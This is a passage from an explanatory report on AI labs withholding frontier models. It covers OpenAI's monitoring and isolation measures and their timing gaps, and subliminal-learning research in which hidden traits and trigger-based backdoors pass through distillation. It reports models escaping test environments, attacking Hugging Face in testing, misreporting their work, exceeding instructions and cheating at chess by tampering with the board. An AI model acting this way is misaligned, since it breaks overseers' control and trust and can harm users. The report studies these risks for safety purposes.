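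Because Axios did not name its sources, outsiders can't judge how senior they were or what they had seen firsthand. Two dozen people are a small share of two large companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The account is more credible where it matches what the companies have said publicly. OpenAI had already disclosed the escapes from its test environments and cancelled a model partly because the model misreported its work. There is much less public evidence for the claim that control was at times impossible.

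Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that employees were considering a compromise, which was to offer advanced systems through business, scientific and mathematical applications without giving the public their full capabilities. This would limit misuse by customers, but researchers warned that testing and using the systems internally would still be risky.

### Stricter conditions for training and internal use

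OpenAI has accepted the main point of the objection, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and other internal networks, and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

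OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which a model used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it generates text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert suggested that the model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored.

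Under those targets, nearly an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a decision to stop, and an agent working at machine speed can do a lot in half an hour. In November, OpenAI described a control room that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports, but that doesn't shorten the time it takes to decide to give the order.

The September incident is the best available test of the August measures, which failed to keep the system offline. When OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, it cut off live internet access and gave its agents stored copies of web pages to practise on. It had good reason to do so because, according to Business Standard, its own testing agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still allowed limited access. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's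 *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what improvements it would need to see.

These measures mainly address harm by the model. Stronger isolation should also make theft harder, but it does little to stop an authorised employee with bad intentions. The ban on internet access covers training but not internal deployment. Anthropic, too, has had gaps in monitoring internal use. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance from the company's August report in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

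In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the safety check to before the model is finished. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Some of this resembles what Apollo recommended in 2025. Stix and colleagues wanted companies to test models for scheming before using them internally, limit which staff could use them, and set up two internal bodies to oversee the decision to use them. They also wanted companies to share information and plan for emergencies with government agencies. Apollo is now checking part of OpenAI's work. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months inside the company and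 assess several claims, including that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use.

Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and to let regulators block either step, Mathur reports. Such a law would apply to Model 2, which a law triggered only by public release would not cover.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

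Anthropic's November announcement included a rule that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research intended to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

The wait gives Anthropic time to find serious faults in a model before the model helps to design the next one. It is short compared with the time that a model spends in use. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, or one upgrade about every 76 days. If each had counted as a new frontier model, the wait would have taken up about 18% of the time between them:

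14 / 76 ≈ 0.18.

Even this overstates the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The rule delays only the extra help the new model would have given them. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, which appears to be a longer version of the same rule. At Anthropic's recent pace, a wait that long would last most or all of the time until the next upgrade.

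The exemption for safety work is hard to avoid, since nobody can find out whether a model is safe without running it. But it also exempts some of the riskiest activity. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and such a test would probably count as safety or security work under a rule like Anthropic's. The 14-day wait therefore offers little protection against harm during testing, and none against theft.

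Safety research can also be hard to tell from capabilities research. Improving the system that grades a model's behaviour in training may make the next model both more honest and better at its job. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line itself, where outsiders can't see it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check how staff classify their work, if they have the access Amodei promised. Without that check, a team under pressure could describe a capabilities project as safety work and start it on the first day.

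### Which of the four risks decoupling lowers

Compared with a public release, holding a model back clearly lowers only the risk of theft, and only modestly, because fewer machines store the weights. It also keeps the model from doing harm in customers' systems, but the July and September incidents happened during testing and training, where holding back a release has no effect. Employees and contractors have the same access either way.

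Holding back a model may even increase the risk from building its successors. A company that isn't serving its strongest model to millions of customers has more computing power left for research, and the model can help with that research. Whether holding the model back makes the company safer depends on what else the company does, such as limiting the model's permissions, monitoring its work and keeping it out of the next training run until someone has checked it.

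## How a stronger model's abilities and traits reach a lighter one

Training is the hardest of the six links to undo. A held-back model that helps train a chatbot can pass on both abilities the company wants the public to have and habits nobody has noticed yet.

### Distillation, step by step

In distillation, researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the one that learns to imitate it the student.

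In the simplest version, engineers collect prompts, such as coding problems, and have the teacher answer them. They then adjust the student's weights to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the startup Thinking Machines Lab used output from existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, to train its first model, Inkling.

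A richer version uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) A company that runs both models can record the teacher's probabilities and train the student to match them. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which in its simplest form is

**L = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)**

Here p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to the word w, q(w) is the probability the student gives it, and the sum runs over all possible words. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only three next words are possible.

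| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.555 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.137 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.115 |

The loss is about 0.81. Training raises the student's probability for Canberra and lowers its probabilities for the other two. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would fall to about 0.61, the lowest value possible here. It can't reach zero because the teacher doesn't put all its probability on one answer.

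Engineers who have only the teacher's written answer can use the same formula, giving a probability of 1 to the word the teacher wrote. If that word is "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. One answer doesn't show that the teacher gives Sydney a higher probability than Melbourne, but thousands would, because the teacher would write "Sydney" about 15% of the time and "Melbourne" less often. Written answers can therefore convey much the same information as the teacher's probabilities, but the student needs many more of them.

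In a third version, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each word. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes growing use of this method. A company that used it could truthfully say that its lighter model had never trained on text written by the held-back one.

### When the stronger model only grades or selects

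A stronger model can also shape a lighter one by grading its attempts at a task, or by reading existing data and choosing which examples to keep.

A stronger model can pass on its preferences either by writing a lighter model's training data or by selecting it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a selection method called Logit-Linear Selection. Researchers give a teacher model a trait through its instructions, have it score existing examples, and keep the ones that score highest. A student model trained on those examples can pick up the trait, even though the teacher wrote none of them. A company that tracks only who wrote its training data would miss this influence.

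### The subliminal learning experiments

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait from its output and trained a student on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction. After training, it named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The researchers also trained a control student on numbers from an ordinary copy of the model, which let them rule out number training alone as the cause.

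In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Each teacher generated 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers used 10,000 of them after filtering. They also tested new traits, including a preference for particular politicians. With Alibaba's Qwen model, the student trained on number sequences from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

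The numbers contained no obvious sign of the trait. A simple classifier trained to distinguish between ordinary sequences and those from a teacher that favored pandas scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing. The effect varied by model and animal. It was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the French model Ministral, and Qwen students became less likely to name some animals, such as elephants, after training on numbers from teachers that favored them.

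A favourite animal is a trivial trait, so *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills and more troubling habits can pass in the same way. The researchers trained student models on material filtered to remove anything related to the trait being tested.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
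| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | 0.0% for male names | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Number sequences | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly all games |

The chess student played against a program so strong that the student could win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The French habit is a harmless stand-in for a backdoor, behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The student's training data contained neither the trigger nor the French, and a tester who never typed a woman's name would have found nothing unusual.

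Training on the teacher's word probabilities made transfer much easier. A student also picked up the French habit from written numbers alone, but it needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000 and used French less often. In another test, a student partly learned an arbitrary mathematical function from its teacher's probabilities. It explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. When trained on the teacher's written words instead, the student learned the answer format but nothing useful about the function.

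### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how training on unrelated data can transfer a trait. A model with only two weights, whose output is their sum, illustrates the idea. Learning a trait raises the teacher's first weight by 0.3 and its second by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.4. A student with the same starting weights then trains to match the new output. The sum doesn't show which weight changed more, so training raises both by 0.2. This moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's, even though it trained only on the sum.

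In a real model, let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of how much each visible output responds to each weight near the starting point. The teacher's visible outputs have then shifted by Jd. To reproduce that shift, the student's first training step changes its weights by s = aJᵀJd, where a is a small positive number and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results shows whether they point the same way:

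**d · s = a |Jd|² ≥ 0**

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. If the trait has altered the visible outputs in any way, the step points partly towards the teacher's change. This holds whatever the training data is about. If the student starts from different weights, its table J differs from the teacher's, so the expression is no longer a square and can be negative.

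*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only a small step near the shared starting point, whereas real distillation takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined what happens later, using a small handwritten-digit recognition network with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student then identified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

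Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each training step that happened to improve digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. The removed part was tiny at each step, but it pointed toward better digit recognition in about 78% of steps, so its effect added up.

Later experiments have weakened the rule that teacher and student must share a starting model. Tang and colleagues found that animal preferences transferred between small models with different starting weights, though the transfer was usually far weaker when the students trained on written numbers. Among students that beat every control, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when their starting weights and the order of their training data both differed. Dubiński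 and colleagues, however, found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen to a model made by Nvidia.

With on-policy distillation, however, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some of different sizes. This transfer was easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. When the researchers removed these names from the loss, transfer fell sharply, and in one test between models of different sizes it almost disappeared.

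### What a chatbot could inherit from a model under review

A lighter model with fewer weights can't start from the same weights as a larger held-back one, which offers some protection against subliminal learning. But the lighter model may be an earlier version of the same size. Kitkana and Arora also note that engineers often build a student's starting weights from the teacher's because this improves distillation. A company that does this may create the conditions for subliminal learning.

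Suppose a company distils its held-back model's coding skill into the chatbot while the release review is still under way. Months later, reviewers discover that the held-back model cheats on one kind of task. By then, the public may have been using a chatbot with a weaker form of that habit. The company tested the chatbot before release, but nobody knew to look for the habit, which, like the French answers, might appear only after an unusual trigger.

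Removing suspicious examples from the data may not help, since the experiments above also used filtered data. Rewording the examples isn't reliable either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden traits can survive faithful paraphrasing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares models trained on several datasets to stop a trait from showing when only a minority of the datasets carry it. The method doesn't prevent a student from learning the trait from a dataset that carries it.

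No one knows how often this happens in commercial chatbots. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, and they chose some unusual training settings that strengthened it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect weakened or vanished when the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, differed between training and testing. Companies often change these instructions, which may suppress an inherited trait. But a test with one set of instructions could also miss a trait that appears with another.

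A company could avoid most of the problem by reviewing the held-back model before using it as a teacher or grader. If it has already trained the lighter model, it should at least retest that model for every fault reviewers find in the stronger one.

### How the gap narrowed in September 2026

Lighter models can also catch up without help from a held-back one. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other.

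Anthropic's Opus 5.5 sat a tier below Fable 5.1, the company's best public model at the time. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it performed at Fable 5.1's level on most work. It cost 60% less than Fable 5.1, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Opus 5.5 scored 1,846 to Fable 5.1's 1,735, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*.

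Opus 5.5 also caught up in cybersecurity, the field that had worried Anthropic most. It matched or beat Mythos 5.1, the version reserved for vetted partners, on every cybersecurity test that Anthropic reported. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5 the same kind of safeguards as Fable 5.1, including a fallback to Opus 4.8 for most cybersecurity requests. If Anthropic had been relying on the Opus line being weaker to keep Mythos-level hacking skill from the public, an ordinary upgrade would have defeated that plan. A company can therefore end the benefit of holding back a model by releasing a new chatbot with comparable abilities.

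OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which The Straits Times describes as cheaper, faster versions of GPT-6 Astra in *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. Sol cost a fifth as much as Astra per token, and Luna a hundredth as much. Both were less capable than Astra, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Rolls Out Cheaper GPT-6 Sol & Luna Models* that OpenAI said it had used similar training methods for all three. Similar methods are compatible with distillation from Astra but aren't evidence of it.

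Users could narrow the gap further by having the cheaper model work longer. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before they answer. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that Sol at very high effort beat Astra at low effort on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows across many software tools. On OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, Luna at higher effort matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost. Free users of OpenAI's desktop app thus had a model about as reliable on facts as the one OpenAI had limited to about 20 partners three months earlier, although factual accuracy was not the ability that had worried officials.

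Tools can also make up for a model's weaknesses. A model that miscounts letters can write a short program to count them, and one that lacks a fact can search for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5, released in July, could build its own tools in code when it needed them. A company may therefore narrow the gap between its chatbot and a stronger model by giving the chatbot a search engine or a place to run code, without changing the underlying model.

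### Measuring the gap fairly

For any field, such as cybersecurity or biology, the capability gap is

**gap = held-back model's best score − lighter model's best score**

"Best" means the highest score a tester can get with any reasonable combination of prompts, tools and effort. Suppose a held-back model scores 70%, while the lighter one scores 40% at its default setting and 60% with a search tool and more effort. The gap is 10 points, but a company that tested the lighter model only at its default setting would report a 30-point gap.

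Testers measuring the gap between the two models need to give both the same tests, the same choice of tools and the same limits on time and spending. OpenAI's comparison of Sol at very high effort with Astra at low effort helps customers decide what to buy, but it doesn't measure the gap, because Astra can also run at higher effort. Testers also need to try several settings, since the highest isn't always the best. On two coding benchmarks, Opus 5 did slightly worse at maximum effort than at the setting below it. The developer of one benchmark explained to The Decoder that the model had started rewriting code that didn't need changing.

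Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that declines a dangerous task scores zero on it. Anthropic therefore used a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. That version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Thinking Machines went further with Inkling, retraining the model to find the most harm it could do. A lighter model with public weights needs this kind of test because anyone can retrain it.

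An average across fields can hide an important gap in one of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the July model as close to Fable 5 in general intelligence but behind Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 in virology, though. Two months later, the comparison had changed in only one of these fields.

| Field | Opus 5 in July | Opus 5.5 in September |
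|---|---|---|
| Coding and office work | Close to Fable 5, and ahead on some tests | Level with Fable 5.1 on most work, and ahead on some tests |
| Cybersecurity | Behind Mythos 5 | Level with or ahead of Mythos 5.1 on every reported test |
| Biology | Slightly ahead of Mythos 5 in virology | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |

The measured gap between two models also depends on the length of the tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. A set of short questions could therefore show almost no gap between two models that differ greatly on a week-long project. A company should report results for short and long tasks separately, and measure again whenever it gives the lighter model new tools.

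### Withholding outputs from rivals

Holding back a model prevents one kind of distillation, in which competitors train their own models on its answers. ChinaTalk therefore expected an industry-wide hold to slow Chinese developers as well as American ones.

A company that sells access to a strong model, unlike one that keeps its model entirely private, needs safeguards against people using the model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic introduced one called preserved thinking with Fable 5.1 and also applied it to Opus 5.5. It prevents developers from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which Anthropic says makes it harder to copy the model's abilities on a large scale. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that for Opus 5.5 the safeguard covers only API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

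Outsiders are less able than the company to copy a stronger model, because they usually see its written answers rather than its full word probabilities, and they rarely have the weights its training started from. They can still copy useful skills if they collect enough answers, but their models are less likely to pick up its hidden traits.

This benefit is weaker if the company distils the held-back model into its lighter chatbot, because competitors can then train on the chatbot's answers and gain some of the stronger model's ability. Their copy would probably be worse, since the students in these experiments usually fell well short of their teachers.

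### Removing one dangerous ability

Another proposal is to remove a strong model's dangerous abilities and leave the rest intact, which would let developers release some models they would otherwise hold back. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) examines whether developers can do this for abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, either by choosing the training data or by changing the model afterwards. The company has a particular interest in this because it publishes its models' weights and can't take them back. It calls the idea an active research question rather than an established solution.

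The evidence is most encouraging for biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did just as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning it during 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

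*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and fragments from training data instead of whole documents, with medicine as the test subject. After this filtering, models with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much computing to learn medicine. The filtering worked better on larger models.

Even with filtering, the *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best when the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere, and a chatbot with web access also needs other safeguards.

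It is also unclear whether the results hold for the strongest models, which are far larger than those in either study. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, finds the positive results hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI. A commenter replying to him in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* objected that a truly intelligent model could work out the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology. Filtering worked better on larger models, which counts against this objection, but only over the range of sizes the researchers tested.

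Hacking ability is probably harder to remove than biological knowledge, because it draws on the programming skill that customers pay for. Anthropic avoided cybersecurity training for Opus 5. thezvi considered this a partial success, since Opus 5 couldn't chain exploits together as Mythos 5 could, but on dangerous tasks it was still closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8. thezvi predicted that keeping the model smaller and leaving out such training would not work for long. Two months later, Opus 5.5 had closed the gap on Anthropic's reported tests.

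Distillation could also restore an ability that data filtering removed. In the letter-counting experiment, the researchers deleted every prompt and answer with words related to counting letters or spelling, and the student still became much better at counting letters. A company that filters a dangerous subject out of its lighter model's data, then distils that model from an unfiltered held-back one, should test the lighter model's ability in that subject again after distillation.

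## Who gains and who loses when the strongest models stay private

A company that keeps its strongest model from attackers also keeps it from competitors, independent researchers and everyone else, while its own staff go on using it. Critics object that this concentrates power, removes outside scrutiny and lets a company pass off a business decision as caution. These objections apply even when withholding the model achieves everything its supporters want.

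### Whether labs will stop selling their best models

The objection about power begins with the claim that a lab could earn more by using its best model than by selling access to it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* made this case in July 2026. If one or two labs are far ahead, they earn the most by selling their models at a high markup. If several labs are level, competition drives down the price of models, and the profit goes to whoever builds the best products with them. The article places OpenAI and Anthropic between these cases, with a narrow lead, so they might earn more by keeping their newest models private and building products that competitors using older models can't match.

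Outside developers would have a lot to lose. They paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, triple the previous year's figure (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*). The main sellers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also make products that compete with their customers'. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding product Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. So a lab will sometimes withhold a model for competitive reasons, though Anthropic withheld Claude from one customer rather than from everyone.

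The same $37 billion is a good reason to doubt that labs will stop selling. Big Technology concedes that hoarding would probably destroy their income from developers just as they prepare to go public. Altman rejected the idea in an interview that week, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands". His statement doesn't bind OpenAI, but OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly acted in line with it, and both continued to release strong new models through the autumn. Anthropic's internal-only Model 2 is the closest known case to what the article describes, but it was a modest improvement.

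Ramzanali and Wheeler want a law against unjust discrimination in the price, speed or quality of access to models, including favouring a lab's own applications. Withholding a model for safety reasons could conflict with such a law if the company built its own products on that model. The decision would be easier to defend if the company kept the model out of its products too. Competitors could then match everything it sells using models on the market, although its engineers might still work faster than theirs.

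### From a business advantage to political power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines a more extreme version of the objection, in which a few people have exclusive access to AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A coup today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse to take part or warn others. With such AI, a small group could develop weapons or break into military systems with much less human help.

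Forethought expects that holding back models for safety will contribute to unequal access. Companies will probably never release the most dangerous abilities, and will release others only after a delay. Meanwhile, executives or senior officials could demand unrestricted access for themselves, citing productivity or national security, and hide how capable the model is.

A hold alone doesn't produce that outcome. Forethought says the danger depends on AI much more advanced than the models of April 2025, and it also depends on how far behind everyone else is. On the trend METR reported in November 2026, a four-month lead roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. If the public stayed two years behind, the ratio would be

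2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100.

This is only an illustration, since it assumes the trend continues and leaves out political skill. But it shows why the length of a hold matters so much. Google's 13 days with Argon gave its staff little they could use against anyone, whereas a company that kept improving a private model for years could build up a very large advantage. The objection is therefore strongest against models that no review will ever lead a lab to release.

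In a podcast interview reported in NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*, Altman named two ways that AI could go badly wrong. Humans could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could become far more powerful than everyone else. "I don't think only us having it is good either," he said. He would prefer several companies to have competing systems. Competition would stop any one lab from dominating, but if every lab kept its best model private, a handful of companies would still have abilities that nobody else did.

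### Vetted outsiders, and who chooses them

The usual reply is to share a held-back model with selected outsiders. Forethought recommends this, with different rules for different abilities. It says hacking ability should go first to people who protect critical systems, with several groups monitoring how they use it. Strategic ability should normally go to the public, or at least to employees, auditors and representatives of all the main political parties.

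Project Glasswing followed the first part of this advice, but Anthropic chose the members. AFV's *Se l’accesso alla IA è una questione tra colossi privati* (2026), an Italian commentary, covers the 14 publicly named recipients, out of about 40: five technology giants, three security companies, five large banks and the Linux Foundation. All were American, and four (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute also had access, but AFV found no university, independent researcher or civil-society group with access. AFV accepts that choosing companies that run critical infrastructure makes sense for defence. The four investors would be natural choices on that basis, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether their stakes helped them get selected.

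In April, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials were concerned about security, but they also believed that Anthropic was short of computing power and feared that more users would limit the government's own access to the model, a concern unrelated to whether the companies could be trusted.

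Two unnamed people told CNBC that by July the administration was dictating who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases, and Constantin (*The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026) adds that the White House called participation voluntary. Both accounts may describe the same arrangement, because a company that recently had to disable its newest models for every customer to comply with a government order will take a government request seriously.

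Accounts of GPT-5.6 differ in a similar way. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes the first users as government-approved. OpenAI's statement, which Combs (2026) quotes in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Telling officials who is on a list gives them much less power than letting them remove names. The title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* indicates that even companies that wanted to join found the process hard to follow.

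Giving the White House control of the access list transfers the power but leaves it concentrated. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to misuse exclusive access, so it wants legislators and independent auditors to have access too. John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, similarly complained to Combs about a few people controlling the technology without "democratic transparency and accountability". Publishing the criteria, allowing appeals, and giving the choice to more than one body would help.

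Selective access also gets harder to enforce as the list of approved users grows. A handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Adding universities and civil-society groups would make access fairer but would also give outsiders more accounts to steal or borrow.

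### What nobody outside can find or see

When a company releases a model, users report problems, researchers analyse it, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company discloses.

A large public is especially good at running into rare faults. If a fault appears in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

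**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions. Testers who run 10,000 ordinary sessions have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while in a million public sessions it is almost certain to appear, though someone still has to recognise it as a fault. Skilled testers have better odds than this because they deliberately look for faults. But public use of the lighter model cannot reveal a fault that exists only in the stronger one.

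Outsiders found a way around Fable 5's filters shortly after its launch, which Anthropic understood to be the reason for the government's June directive. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* reports that the discovery apparently came from Amazon. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Amazon's cloud division was already a Glasswing partner, so a private trial of Fable's filters might have revealed the weakness before the public had the model, which is a point in favour of vetted testing.

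The public also loses some understanding of how capable AI has become. Stix and colleagues argued that past releases had allowed "some degree of extrapolation for the future" and so helped society prepare, as quoted in JikGuard's *Researchers sound alarm*. People who see only lighter models will extrapolate from the wrong starting point. By Amodei's account, the hold on Mythos Preview began in February 2026, but the public first heard of the model in late March, when Fortune published *Anthropic says testing Mythos powerful new AI model after data leak* (2026). Stratechery's reviewer tried Fable in June and wrote that it made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 feel "small and dumb". That is one person's impression, but anyone judging the state of AI by those two models in May would have underestimated it.

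Regulators don't see much more. Kwon and Casper examined the laws in place at the start of 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both call for quarterly summaries of internal use. They also call for reports of serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires companies to hand over the underlying test data or sets up an independent way to check the summaries.

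### Test results in place of a release

A company can reply that it can inform the public about a model without releasing it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but published a 244-page document on it, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic restricts public access to AI model Mythos after laboratory escape*. It also gave early access to AISI, which found that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* concluded from such independent tests that the danger was real but "more bounded than the company has implied".

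This is a good answer to the worry about public understanding. Someone who read those results in April would have had a fairly accurate idea of what the model could do, even if they had never used it. In one respect, they would have understood it better than someone who read only Anthropic's account. Publishing the results in February, when the hold began, would have helped even more.

Testing by invited outsiders is a weaker answer to the worry about missed faults. A few testers can't try everything that millions of users would, and they need the company's permission to start. Some evidence also has to stay secret for a while. Scientific American reports that 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Longer tests by more outside groups would narrow the gap between invited testing and public use, as would placing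 evaluators inside the company.

When a public release exposes a model's faults, users suffer the consequences. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been released as planned, customers would have discovered its tendency to exceed instructions when it exceeded theirs. A company can avoid this by letting outsiders test the model before releasing it. The later release still brings most of the scrutiny that an immediate one would have, but a model that is never released doesn't get that scrutiny.

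### Why a mixed motive weakens a company's word

Google had two reasons for giving Bard a smaller model in 2023, and Anthropic had at least two for holding back Mythos Preview. In drafts that leaked in March, Anthropic described the model as "very expensive for us to serve", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos with dramatically higher scores*. Anthropic wrote that it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release. It also warned about hacking in the same drafts. Both reasons are easy to believe because Anthropic wrote them down before any critic could ask for them.

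Holding back a model also protects it from imitators. Xataka reports that around the end of September, OpenAI shut down a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI attributed the campaign partly to people linked to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A model that is too dangerous to release also attracts attention. Stratechery expresses some sympathy for cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing, since the company released a version of the supposedly dangerous model two months later. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that this release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public.

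Holding back a model can improve safety whatever the company's motive. If it keeps a hacking tool from criminals for two months, the benefit is the same whether the company wanted to stop criminals or save on computing costs.

Motive matters when outsiders have to take the company's word for something, such as how dangerous the model is or when it will be safe to release. A hold is evidence of concern for safety only to the extent that a company without that concern would have acted differently. In terms of odds,

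**new odds = old odds × P(hold | safety matters) / P(hold | only business matters)**

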